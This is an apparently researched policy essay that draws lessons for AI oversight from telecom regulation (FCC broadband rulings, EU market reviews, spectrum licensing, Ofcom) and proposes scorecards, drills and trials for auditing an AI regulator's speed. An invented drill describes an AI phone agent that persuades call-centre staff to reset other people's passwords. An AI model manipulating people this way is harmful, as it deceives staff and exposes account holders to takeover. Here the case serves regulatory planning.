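The courts upheld both decisions because they then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted the law itself in *In re MCP No. 185* (2 January 2025). Three judges there held that broadband is an information service, which the law defines as "the offering of a capability" for retrieving information, among other things. The FCC argued that a broadband company merely carries data that Netflix stores and supplies. The judges answered that the company still gives its customers the capability to retrieve that data. They relied partly on dictionaries from the 1990s because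 they had to decide what the words meant when Congress chose them.

The judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations", and they probably have done so for federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) notes that Congress could still change the law, and that states such as California and New York have their own net neutrality rules, which the FCC probably can't override. Four public interest groups decided not to appeal, but they expect to raise the issue in a future case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025).

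The ruling ended the political reversals, but it also stopped the FCC from adapting. If broadband changes again, the FCC will have to apply a definition from the dial-up era unless Congress acts.

### How Europe reviews its telecom markets

The EU has avoided much of this argument by regulating according to market power instead of type of service. Under the system it adopted in 2002, a national regulator may impose special duties on a telecom company only after analysing a market and finding the company dominant in it. *Market definitions in the new European regulatory framework for electronic communications* (De Streel, 2003) describes this borrowing from competition law as one of the reform's most striking features.

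Suppose a former state monopoly owns the only telephone line into most homes in a country. The regulator first asks whether households would have a real choice of broadband without special rules. If they would not, it looks further up the supply chain for the cause, which here is the line that rival companies need to rent.

The regulator then applies three tests from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2020/2245* (2020). The market must have high and lasting barriers to entry, it must show no tendency towards effective competition, and ordinary competition law must be too weak or slow to solve the problem. If the market meets all three, the regulator examines whether any company is dominant. A market share above 50% is normally strong evidence of dominance. If the regulator finds a dominant company, it can require that company to rent out its lines, treat all customers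 alike and charge prices based on cost.

The regulator normally has to repeat the analysis within five years. If another company has laid fibre in the cities by then, the regulator may remove the duties there and keep them in the countryside. It must remove the duties wherever it no longer finds a dominant company.

The Commission publishes a list of markets that probably need regulation, so that each country doesn't have to start from nothing. The list had 18 markets in 2003, seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020. The two left are local access to the fixed network and dedicated connections for businesses.

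### What shortened the list

Competition explains only part of this decline. One of the four entries on the 2014 list covered two markets, so the Commission removed three markets in 2020. Two of them concerned call termination, the fee one telephone company charges another to deliver a call. Every company still has a monopoly over calls to its own customers. *Future electronic communications product and service markets subject to ex-ante regulation*, a study for the Commission by Godlovitch, Hocepied and colleagues, found that these markets could come off the list because another EU rule would cap the fees. The Commission adopted that cap on the same day as the new list.

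The third was central access, in which a company rents capacity from a point deep inside another's network. Here the Commission did rely on competition instead of regulation, because many rivals had built their own networks out to the local exchange. But those rivals had often started by renting from the former monopoly, which regulators had required to rent to them, so earlier regulation had helped to create the competition the Commission now relied on.

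Some earlier cuts had a different cause. Seven of the 18 markets on the 2003 list were retail markets, and the Commission dropped them over the next two revisions, partly because it expected duties on wholesale suppliers to protect households well enough. The list also exaggerates the change, because a national regulator can still regulate an unlisted market that meets the three tests.

Every EU country followed the routine, so there is no way to tell how many duties would have survived without it. Competition probably gave regulators most of their reasons for removing duties, and the reviews made sure they acted on those reasons. A regulator that did nothing would eventually have broken EU law, because it could not keep a duty without a fresh finding of dominance. Deadlines seem to have helped the Commission too. The law required it to review the list by 21 December 2020, and it adopted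 the new one on 18 December.

The system has had more trouble with new products. The Commission tells regulators not to impose inappropriate duties on emerging markets, but also warns that an upgrade to an existing network is rarely a new market. Companies have good reason to call their upgrades new markets, since this could spare them those duties. Germany passed a law that largely shielded new markets from regulation, which would have helped Deutsche Telekom keep rivals off its faster network. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2009.

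### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

Mobile phone companies need radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals. Because two companies can't usually use the same frequency in the same place, the FCC has to decide who gets a licence. It has tried three methods for mobile services, and in 1997 it told Congress how long each took on average.

| Method | How the FCC chose | Average time from application to licence | Main problem |
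|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | Applicants argued over who would serve the public best | About 24 months | Slow, expensive and subjective |
| Lottery | At random | About 14 months | Speculators |
| Auction | Highest bid | About 8 months | Winners who can't pay |

The FCC first used hearings to award licences in the 30 largest cities, then switched to lotteries in 1984. Since anyone could enter, it received nearly 400,000 applications. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod in Massachusetts and soon sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993.

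The averages are not a fair comparison, because the hearings covered the most valuable cities and the FCC had more experience by the time it held auctions. A quick auction also doesn't guarantee quick service. NextWave bid $4.7 billion for licences in 1996 and then went bankrupt. It fought the FCC over the licences until 2003, and most of the spectrum went unused in the meantime.

The choice of method also mattered less than the decisions that came before it. AT&T proposed a cellular system to the FCC in 1971, and the first commercial service opened in Chicago in 1983. If the FCC had held an auction instead of hearings, it might have saved 16 months of those 12 years. Most of the delay came from deciding which frequencies to set aside and whether AT&T should have a monopoly.

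Hausman (1997) estimated that the delay in introducing cellular service cost American consumers close to $100 billion, and more than $25 billion in a single year. He measured consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have been willing to pay for a service and what it cost them. He had to infer demand for the years when nobody could buy a mobile phone from demand in later years. This could overstate the loss, because the phones of the 1970s would have been heavier and more expensive, and fewer people would have wanted one. Even half his estimate would far exceed anything the FCC could have spent on deciding faster.

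A fast method can also stop working when the regulator's legal authority to use it runs out. In August 2022 the FCC finished auctioning about 8,000 county licences for frequencies suited to 5G. Brattle's *Economic Impact of Delaying the Deployment of Auction 108 2.5 GHz Licenses* (2023) reported that the FCC had still not issued most of them nearly ten months later. T-Mobile, the main winner, paid for the study, so its estimate of $28 billion in lost benefits deserves caution, but the delay is not in dispute. The FCC's authority to hold auctions had expired in March 2023, and its chair believed it could no longer issue the licences. Congress passed a special law that December allowing the FCC to issue them, and it did so 18 months after the auction. Congress did not restore the FCC's general auction authority until July 2025.

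Congress has renewed the FDA's fee programme on time, but the lapse in spectrum auction authority put less pressure on lawmakers. Existing mobile companies kept their spectrum, and agencies such as the Defense Department, which use frequencies that companies want, had little reason to hurry. An expiry date forces a decision only if a lapse would hurt the people who can block the decision.

### Five regulators become one

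In December 2003 the UK replaced five regulators with one, the Office of Communications (Ofcom). According to Public Finance's *Ofcom shows how mergers should work* (2006), the five were two television and radio licensing bodies, a broadcasting standards body, the telephone regulator and the agency that managed radio frequencies. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) attributes the change to convergence, meaning that broadcasting, telephones and the internet were becoming parts of one industry. A company that sold television, broadband and calls over a single cable would otherwise have answered to several regulators.

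The National Audit Office found early evidence of success but warned other public bodies that mergers are "fraught with difficulty and costs". Nobody had decided at the start how to measure whether this merger had worked.

That omission still mattered four years later, when the National Audit Office examined Ofcom again in *The effectiveness of converged regulation* (2010). The Register's *Ofcom fails comms test* (2010) reported that Ofcom was spending about £122 million a year, 27% less than the five bodies it replaced. The National Audit Office described healthy competition in television, mobile and broadband, and gave Ofcom part of the credit for making BT, the former telephone monopoly, open its network to rivals. But Ofcom did not publish how it judged its own success, so the auditors could not tell whether it was meeting its objectives.

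The audits therefore support the claim that the merger saved money. They provide much less evidence on whether Ofcom achieved its purpose of noticing and handling new technology sooner than five separate bodies would have. Companies also continued to challenge its decisions, and the National Audit Office put the cost of appeals at more than £1 million a year from 2007–08.

Ofcom's next big test was outside telecoms, in online safety. In April 2019 the government published plans to make online platforms protect their users from illegal and harmful material, and in 2020 it said it was inclined to choose Ofcom as the regulator. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first main duties took effect in March 2025, 71 months after the plans were published. That is almost as long as the EU took to respond to general-purpose AI.

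Ofcom used the time before the law passed to hire staff and begin research, paying for the work with its income from radio licences until it could charge the platforms. The National Audit Office reported in July 2023 that Ofcom had made a good start. The auditors expected preparations to cost £169 million by March 2025, and noted that Ofcom might have to oversee more than 100,000 services, many of them small or based abroad. The best argument for giving a new task to an established regulator is that a new agency has no existing income to borrow from and no experienced lawyers to move from another department.

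Since the audit came before enforcement, it can't show whether the work has made anyone safer. The law's categories also became outdated quickly. The law as passed in 2023 mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share material with each other. Ofcom has explained that a chatbot may fall outside all of these if it talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and can't produce pornography.

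### The FCC's engineers

The FCC kept its old structure, with separate bureaus for wired networks, wireless networks and broadcasting. By December 2009, most important issues cut across these bureaus. In an audit published that month, GAO found that the structure, together with informal coordination between the bureaus, could limit the FCC's ability to deal with such issues.

The same audit found that the FCC was losing technical expertise as broadband replaced dial-up and Apple launched the iPhone. Between 2003 and 2008, the number of engineers fell by 10% and the number of economists by 14%, according to Government Executive's *Report says size of FCC staff decreased steadily during past decade* (2010). GAO blamed uncompetitive salaries and poor planning. It warned that many of the remaining specialists would be eligible to retire in 2011 and that the FCC's staffing plan set no targets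 for the expertise it needed.

A fall of 10% in five years is moderate, and GAO did not show that it led to worse decisions. But the problem persists. In March 2025 Communications Daily's *FCC Hit by Wave of Retirements Some Raise Brain Drain Concerns* (2025) quoted Michael Copps, a former commissioner, as saying there had already been too much downsizing. Joe Kane, an analyst at a technology think tank, was less worried about the departures, since people come and go all the time, but thought the FCC needed to build up its technical knowledge of spectrum. Neither gave figures on engineers, so it is unclear how the FCC's engineering staff today compares with that of 2008.

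### What carries over to AI

The FCC's 1980 definitions suggest that AI law should describe what a system does for its users rather than how it works. A definition such as "software that takes actions in other people's computer systems" will probably outlast any that mentions language models or training. The 1996 Act shows why lawmakers who let an agency revise a statutory definition should require new evidence for each revision. The FCC's 2017 majority would have found it harder to reverse the 2015 decision if the law had allowed the category to change only after a finding that the service itself had changed.

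An AI oversight body could copy the FCC's first inquiry almost immediately. It could ask hospitals, banks and software companies where AI agents cause problems for them, publish the answers, and wait to see what developers change before writing a rule.

Europe's reviews suggest a way to keep AI duties from staying in force after they are needed. A regulator could impose extra duties on a model after finding it dangerous, and those duties would lapse unless the regulator tested the model again and confirmed the finding. This would work less well than in telecoms for two reasons. Competition lawyers have decades of cases on what counts as dominance, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The EU also designed the telecom reviews to reduce regulation as competition grew, whereas AI reviews would have to add duties as readily as they removed them. AI reviews would also have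 to be far more frequent. The Commission took more than six years to replace its 2014 list, and at the recent rate AI time horizons would double about 20 times in that period.

Spectrum assignment is the telecom example least applicable to AI, because AI developers don't need a licence. Hausman's $100 billion estimate measures what consumers lost because they could not buy a useful product. When an AI regulator is slow, people can usually buy the product anyway, and the delay hurts anyone the product harms. His estimate is a good reason to think carefully before making developers wait for a licence for every model.

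The case for merging regulators is also weaker for AI. Ofcom combined five bodies because their industries were becoming one industry. Hospitals, banks and car makers all use AI, but they are not becoming one industry, and an inspector of medical devices still needs to know medicine. A shared testing hub would suit their regulators better than a merger. Whichever arrangement a government chooses, it should write down beforehand how it will measure success, for example by the number of weeks between a test result and a decision. Ofcom's auditors had no such measure in 2006 or in 2010.

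## Testing whether a regulator can keep pace

An AI oversight body could hire plenty of specialists and have several recent successes, and still fail the next time a model does something unexpected. Yet its managers will usually cite those hires and successes when a legislator or an auditor asks whether it can keep pace.

Staff numbers give some indication of skills, but a skilled tester achieves little if nobody has the job of acting on the results. *Researching City Government Innovation Capacity through Qualitative Deep Dives* (Rogers, Hamilton-Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls individual skills "necessary but not sufficient" for a capable organisation, which also needs suitable rules, roles and incentives.

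A regulator's successes are unreliable evidence of its ability because there are so few of them. Suppose three dangerous new AI capabilities appear in a year, and one office has a 90% chance of catching each while another has a 60% chance. The weaker office has a 22% chance of catching all three, and the stronger one has a 27% chance of missing at least one, so a comparison based on a single year could easily favor the wrong office. Inferring ability from good results is also circular, a flaw that critics found in dynamic capabilities theory. An auditor should therefore check whether the routines exist and run on schedule, and record the findings before looking at the results.

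### The Public Sector Capabilities Index

The most ambitious attempt to measure dynamic capabilities in government is the Public Sector Capabilities Index, which focuses on cities. University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose is developing it with Bloomberg Philanthropies, a charitable foundation. The institute's *The landscape of public sector capacity and capability frameworks, toolkits and indexes* (2024) examined 54 existing schemes and found that hardly anyone had compared how useful they were to governments.

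*Assessing City Government Dynamic Capabilities* (Kattel, Mazzucato and colleagues, 2025) describes the early work, which included 62 interviews and case studies of 15 city governments. By October 2025 the team had worked with more than 200 officials in 45 cities, according to Social Europe's *Restoring Public-Sector Capacity Where It Counts* (2025).

In *Dynamic Capabilities for Human Flourishing*, Kattel distinguishes a city's routines and dynamic capabilities from its structural capacity, meaning its money, legal powers and political backing. He lists five dynamic capabilities: strategic awareness, adapting priorities, building coalitions, learning and experimentation, and reconfiguring delivery. For example, Cape Town surveys residents every year, compares the results over time and shifts its attention to services that are getting worse. An auditor can check each step of that routine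 without first deciding whether the city is well run.

The team planned to publish a first edition of the index in late 2025. Its later report, *Assessing Dynamic Capabilities in City Governments*, describes a four-stage assessment and applies it to a sample of cities, but leaves an index that could cover thousands of cities to future work. So far, the project offers definitions and a method, but no scale against which a regulator could measure itself. In *The Future is Local / Global benchmarks*, the Melbourne Centre for Cities used the project's definitions of the five capabilities to prompt discussion among councils in Victoria, Australia, without scoring them.

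Much of the research behind such assessments relies on interviews and documents, and Rogers and colleagues warn that these tend to capture the official version of events. They cite a study of Gothenburg in Sweden, where officials adopted the language of innovation without changing how they worked. One easy precaution is to ask several people the same question separately. If five employees of an AI office give different answers about who decides what to do after an alarming test result, the office has no routine for it, even if its manual describes one.

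### Scores for national AI rules

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes 25 criteria, in five categories, for scoring countries' AI rules rather than their organisations. Evaluators collect all of a country's official AI documents up to a fixed date and score each criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified), citing the provision that justifies the score. If they can't establish whether a provision exists, they record the criterion as "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

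Nobody has yet applied the framework in full, but Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate it with one item, legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get a 2. They stress that the score measures only legal status, since guidance can describe good practice more clearly than a vague statute.

Two of the criteria directly concern keeping pace: whether a bad test result must lead to a remedy, and whether the country has a defined process for updating its rules. With the default weights, each counts for 4% of the total. A country that went from no update process to a perfect one would gain only 0.16 points on the five-point scale, so a legislator should look at the separate scores and ignore the total.

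The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) is much larger, covering 135 countries and jurisdictions, and includes evidence on how governments carry out their policies. But according to its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the index assesses whether governance measures exist and what they contain, not whether they work. An auditor could not use either instrument to find out how long a test report goes unanswered.

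### Reviews of regulators

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, interviewed staff at regulators across the country for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, published in 2022. It found that many regulators were at an early stage, with gaps in individuals' skills, within organisations and in coordination between them, and it recommended a shared hub for expertise. According to the AI Standards Hub, the government later provided £10 million to help regulators build expertise, but significant needs remained.

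The review separated overseeing AI from using AI, and an auditor should too, because a regulator that uses a chatbot to summarise complaints may know nothing about what the newest models can do.

Regulators can also assess themselves. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* offers three levels of detail, from a quick summary to an assessment of each regulatory activity. It is a good way to start a discussion inside an agency, but managers have a reason to rate their own work generously. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, has criticised a similar reliance on self-assessment by organisations that build or use AI, as Think Digital Partners reported in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

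In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused Britain's financial regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*. The committee found that the Bank of England and the FCA ran no stress tests specific to AI, as Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reported. It also found that the government had not designated any companies under its scheme for supervising outside technology companies on which banks depend, more than a year after setting up the scheme, according to National Technology News' *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*.

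An unused power is especially informative because the regulator can't use the usual excuse that the law doesn't allow it to act. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) records that the committee published replies to its report from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April, 86 days after the report.

Audit offices can also measure how long a regulator takes to act, which is more useful to a legislator than a maturity score. In a 2023 review, the UK's National Audit Office found that the Financial Conduct Authority had begun supervising crypto firms under money-laundering rules in January 2020 but took no enforcement action against illegal operators of crypto cash machines until February 2023.

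### A scorecard

An AI oversight body could fill in the following scorecard every six months from its own records. The warning signs are rough judgements, and an agency should adjust them before it sees its results.

| Measure | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Days from a capability's first appearance to the office's first written record of it | Victims or journalists usually notice first |
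| Decision | Days from that record to a signed decision | Serious findings still undecided after 30 days |
| Rule change | Days from the decision to a new rule in force, with temporary orders listed separately | Temporary orders expire before the rule is ready |
| Compliance | Days until companies must comply and the office can enforce the rule | No inspector ready on the first day |
| Findings answered | Share of serious findings with a recorded decision within 30 days | Below 90%, or a sudden drop in findings classed as serious |
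| Staff | Share of specialist posts vacant, and share of specialists who left in the past year | An essential skill that only one person has |
| Tests | Months since each test's last revision, share of tasks the best model fails, and spending per run | The best model passes almost everything |

The detection period starts before anyone knows about the capability, so its start is hard to date. The office can estimate the date afterwards by running its new test on older models. If a model released ten months ago also passes, detection took at least ten months.

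Unfinished cases can make a regulator look faster than it is, because they don't count towards its average decision time. Suppose a regulator has ten serious findings, decides six of them after 20 days each and leaves the other four undecided after 200 days. Its average decision time is 20 days. The share decided within 30 days is a better measure because it counts all ten findings, and here it is only 60%.

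A decision to do nothing counts as an answer if somebody signs it and gives reasons, and so does a fix by the developer. A member of AISI's team told The Star for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute shares the weaknesses it finds with companies, which try to fix them and report back. An auditor can credit the institute with these fixes only if the institute logs what the company changed and retests the model.

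The scorecard includes spending because cheaper tests can understate what a model can do. AISI warned about this in July, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

An auditor should also check the agency's records against outside sources. They could pick five AI incidents from news reports and court cases, then look for each in the agency's log. An agency can have excellent figures for the incidents it recorded even if it missed others.

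### A drill, day by day

A drill shows where delays arise. In this invented example, a national AI office can order safeguards for six months and make permanent rules. A developer updates an AI agent that makes phone calls, and the agent becomes good at persuading call-centre staff to reset other people's passwords.

| Day | Date | What happens | Stall, and what it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March 2027 | The developer releases the update | |
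| 9 | 10 March | The office runs its usual hacking tests and finds nothing new | The tests are out of date, and none involves a phone call |
| 24 | 25 March | A bank reports strange password resets to the financial regulator | |
| 38 | 8 April | The financial regulator forwards the report | The two agencies have no agreed channel |
| 45 | 15 April | **Detection:** a new test succeeds in 31 of 100 calls, against 2 for the old version | |
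| 64 | 4 May | A committee asks for more evidence | Nobody has defined how much evidence is enough |
| 99 | 8 June | **Decision:** the director orders safeguards | |
| 109 | 18 June | **Interim action:** the temporary order takes effect | |
| 292 | 18 December | The order expires | The temporary power is shorter than the rulemaking procedure |
| 337 | 1 February 2028 | **Binding rule:** the permanent rule enters into force | |
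| 427 | 1 May 2028 | Companies have to comply | |

Detection takes 45 days, the decision 54, the rule change 238 and compliance 90, for a total of 427 days. No safeguard is in force for 244 of those days.

The test on day 9 misses the danger because it examines the model without access to a telephone. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that any law requiring pre-release tests would have to specify whether they cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools and permissions. Including a test with phone access in the standard set could have detected the problem on day 9, saving 36 days.

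The committee's request on day 64 may be reasonable. But with no deadline and no agreed standard of proof, the committee can keep asking, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did. A 14-day limit would have produced a decision by day 59, saving 40 days.

The easiest fix is to let the director extend the temporary order once. An office that looked only at its testing team would have missed this option. The extension would have covered the 135 days between the order's expiry and the day companies had to comply, more time than the other two fixes would have saved together.

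To run such a drill, an auditor can give one tester a realistic file of invented results without warning the rest of the staff. The agency's head has to know, so that no real order goes out. Staff then work on the case at their normal speed until they have a draft order. Lawyers can estimate the timetable for the permanent rule from the legal minimum periods and the dates of the agency's previous rules. Repeating the drill a year later, with another capability and some new staff, would show whether the speed depended on particular people. If an office cannot issue orders, the drill stops at the decision, and the drill report should name who would have to act next.

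### Signs of false capacity

An agency can look capable for years if nobody checks what its activity leads to. The easiest warning sign to miss is that nobody has to answer its reports, because the reports may be excellent. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute said that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but remained disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). An auditor can ask for the five most recent reports and the written reply to each. AISI handled its own testing incident better, publishing an update on 1 October about the changes it had made and the work that remained.

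Pilots that never end are a bad sign. Researchers on an EU-funded project mapped more than 400 innovations in European cities and found that cities often struggle to make them part of normal administration, according to European City Facility's *European cities invited to benchmark capabilities for democratic green transitions*. But Lagonsin (2026), in *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight*, reported that four British regulators had moved generative AI from trials into regular use. Every pilot should have an end date, a person who will decide its future, and a result that would stop it.

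Kattel warns about innovation that depends on "a few heroic champions". An agency can test for this by having a deputy run the next evaluation while the usual leader is on holiday. If the deputy can't find the instructions or gets a very different result, the agency still depends on one talented employee and doesn't yet have a routine.

A regulator can score well for changing rules quickly even if the next government soon reverses the changes. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control exports of advanced chips, but, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, the government rescinded it before it took effect. An auditor should therefore record how many rules are still in force after two years, and whether the others ended because of new evidence or because of a change of president, as with the FCC's later decisions on broadband.

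### Showing that a routine made the difference

If an agency with a strict reply deadline makes good decisions, the reason may be the good director who introduced the deadline rather than the deadline itself. Comparing the agency's record before and after the deadline wouldn't isolate its effect, because the models and the staff will have changed too. Research on city governments hasn't solved this problem either. In *In search of City Government Innovation in Europe*, Rode and Anheier (2026) found little robust evidence on whether innovation by city governments improves policy outcomes. They plan studies that range from comparing cases to estimating causal effects.

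The most convincing design is a randomised trial inside one agency. A computer could assign each new finding at random to either the usual procedure or one with a 14-day reply deadline. If the deadline doubled the share of findings decided within a month from 40% to 80%, about 23 findings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the agency would need nearly 400 in each group, which could take decades. Researchers would also have to check that the deadline hadn't delayed decisions on the other findings.

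Governments can also test a routine by introducing it in stages. Kendall and Kyle (2026) announced on 28 January, in *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, that they had asked 19 British regulators to publish AI plans and report their progress every year. All 19 got the request at the same time, so there is no comparison group among them. If ministers had drawn lots and started with six, researchers could have compared those six with the regulators still waiting, at no cost, though 19 is a small number.

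An agency that already scores its findings for severity can also use a cut-off score to test whether a deadline changes how it handles them. Suppose every finding that scores 70 or more out of 100 must get a reply within 14 days. Findings that score 69 and 71 are probably very similar, so a large difference in how the agency handles them is likely due to the deadline. The comparison fails if testers know the cut-off and adjust scores to fall on one side of it, so whoever assigns the scores shouldn't be responsible for the reply.

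All of these designs can show that a routine speeds up decisions, but faster decisions may be worse, as the dispute over the FDA's deadlines suggests. To measure quality, researchers could run drills in which half of the planted results represent real dangers and half are false alarms caused by faulty tests. An office that ordered safeguards every time would then be wrong in half the cases, however quickly it acted. Measuring actual harm would be better still, but serious AI accidents are rare enough that a study would need many countries or many years, and the routine would probably change before the study ended.
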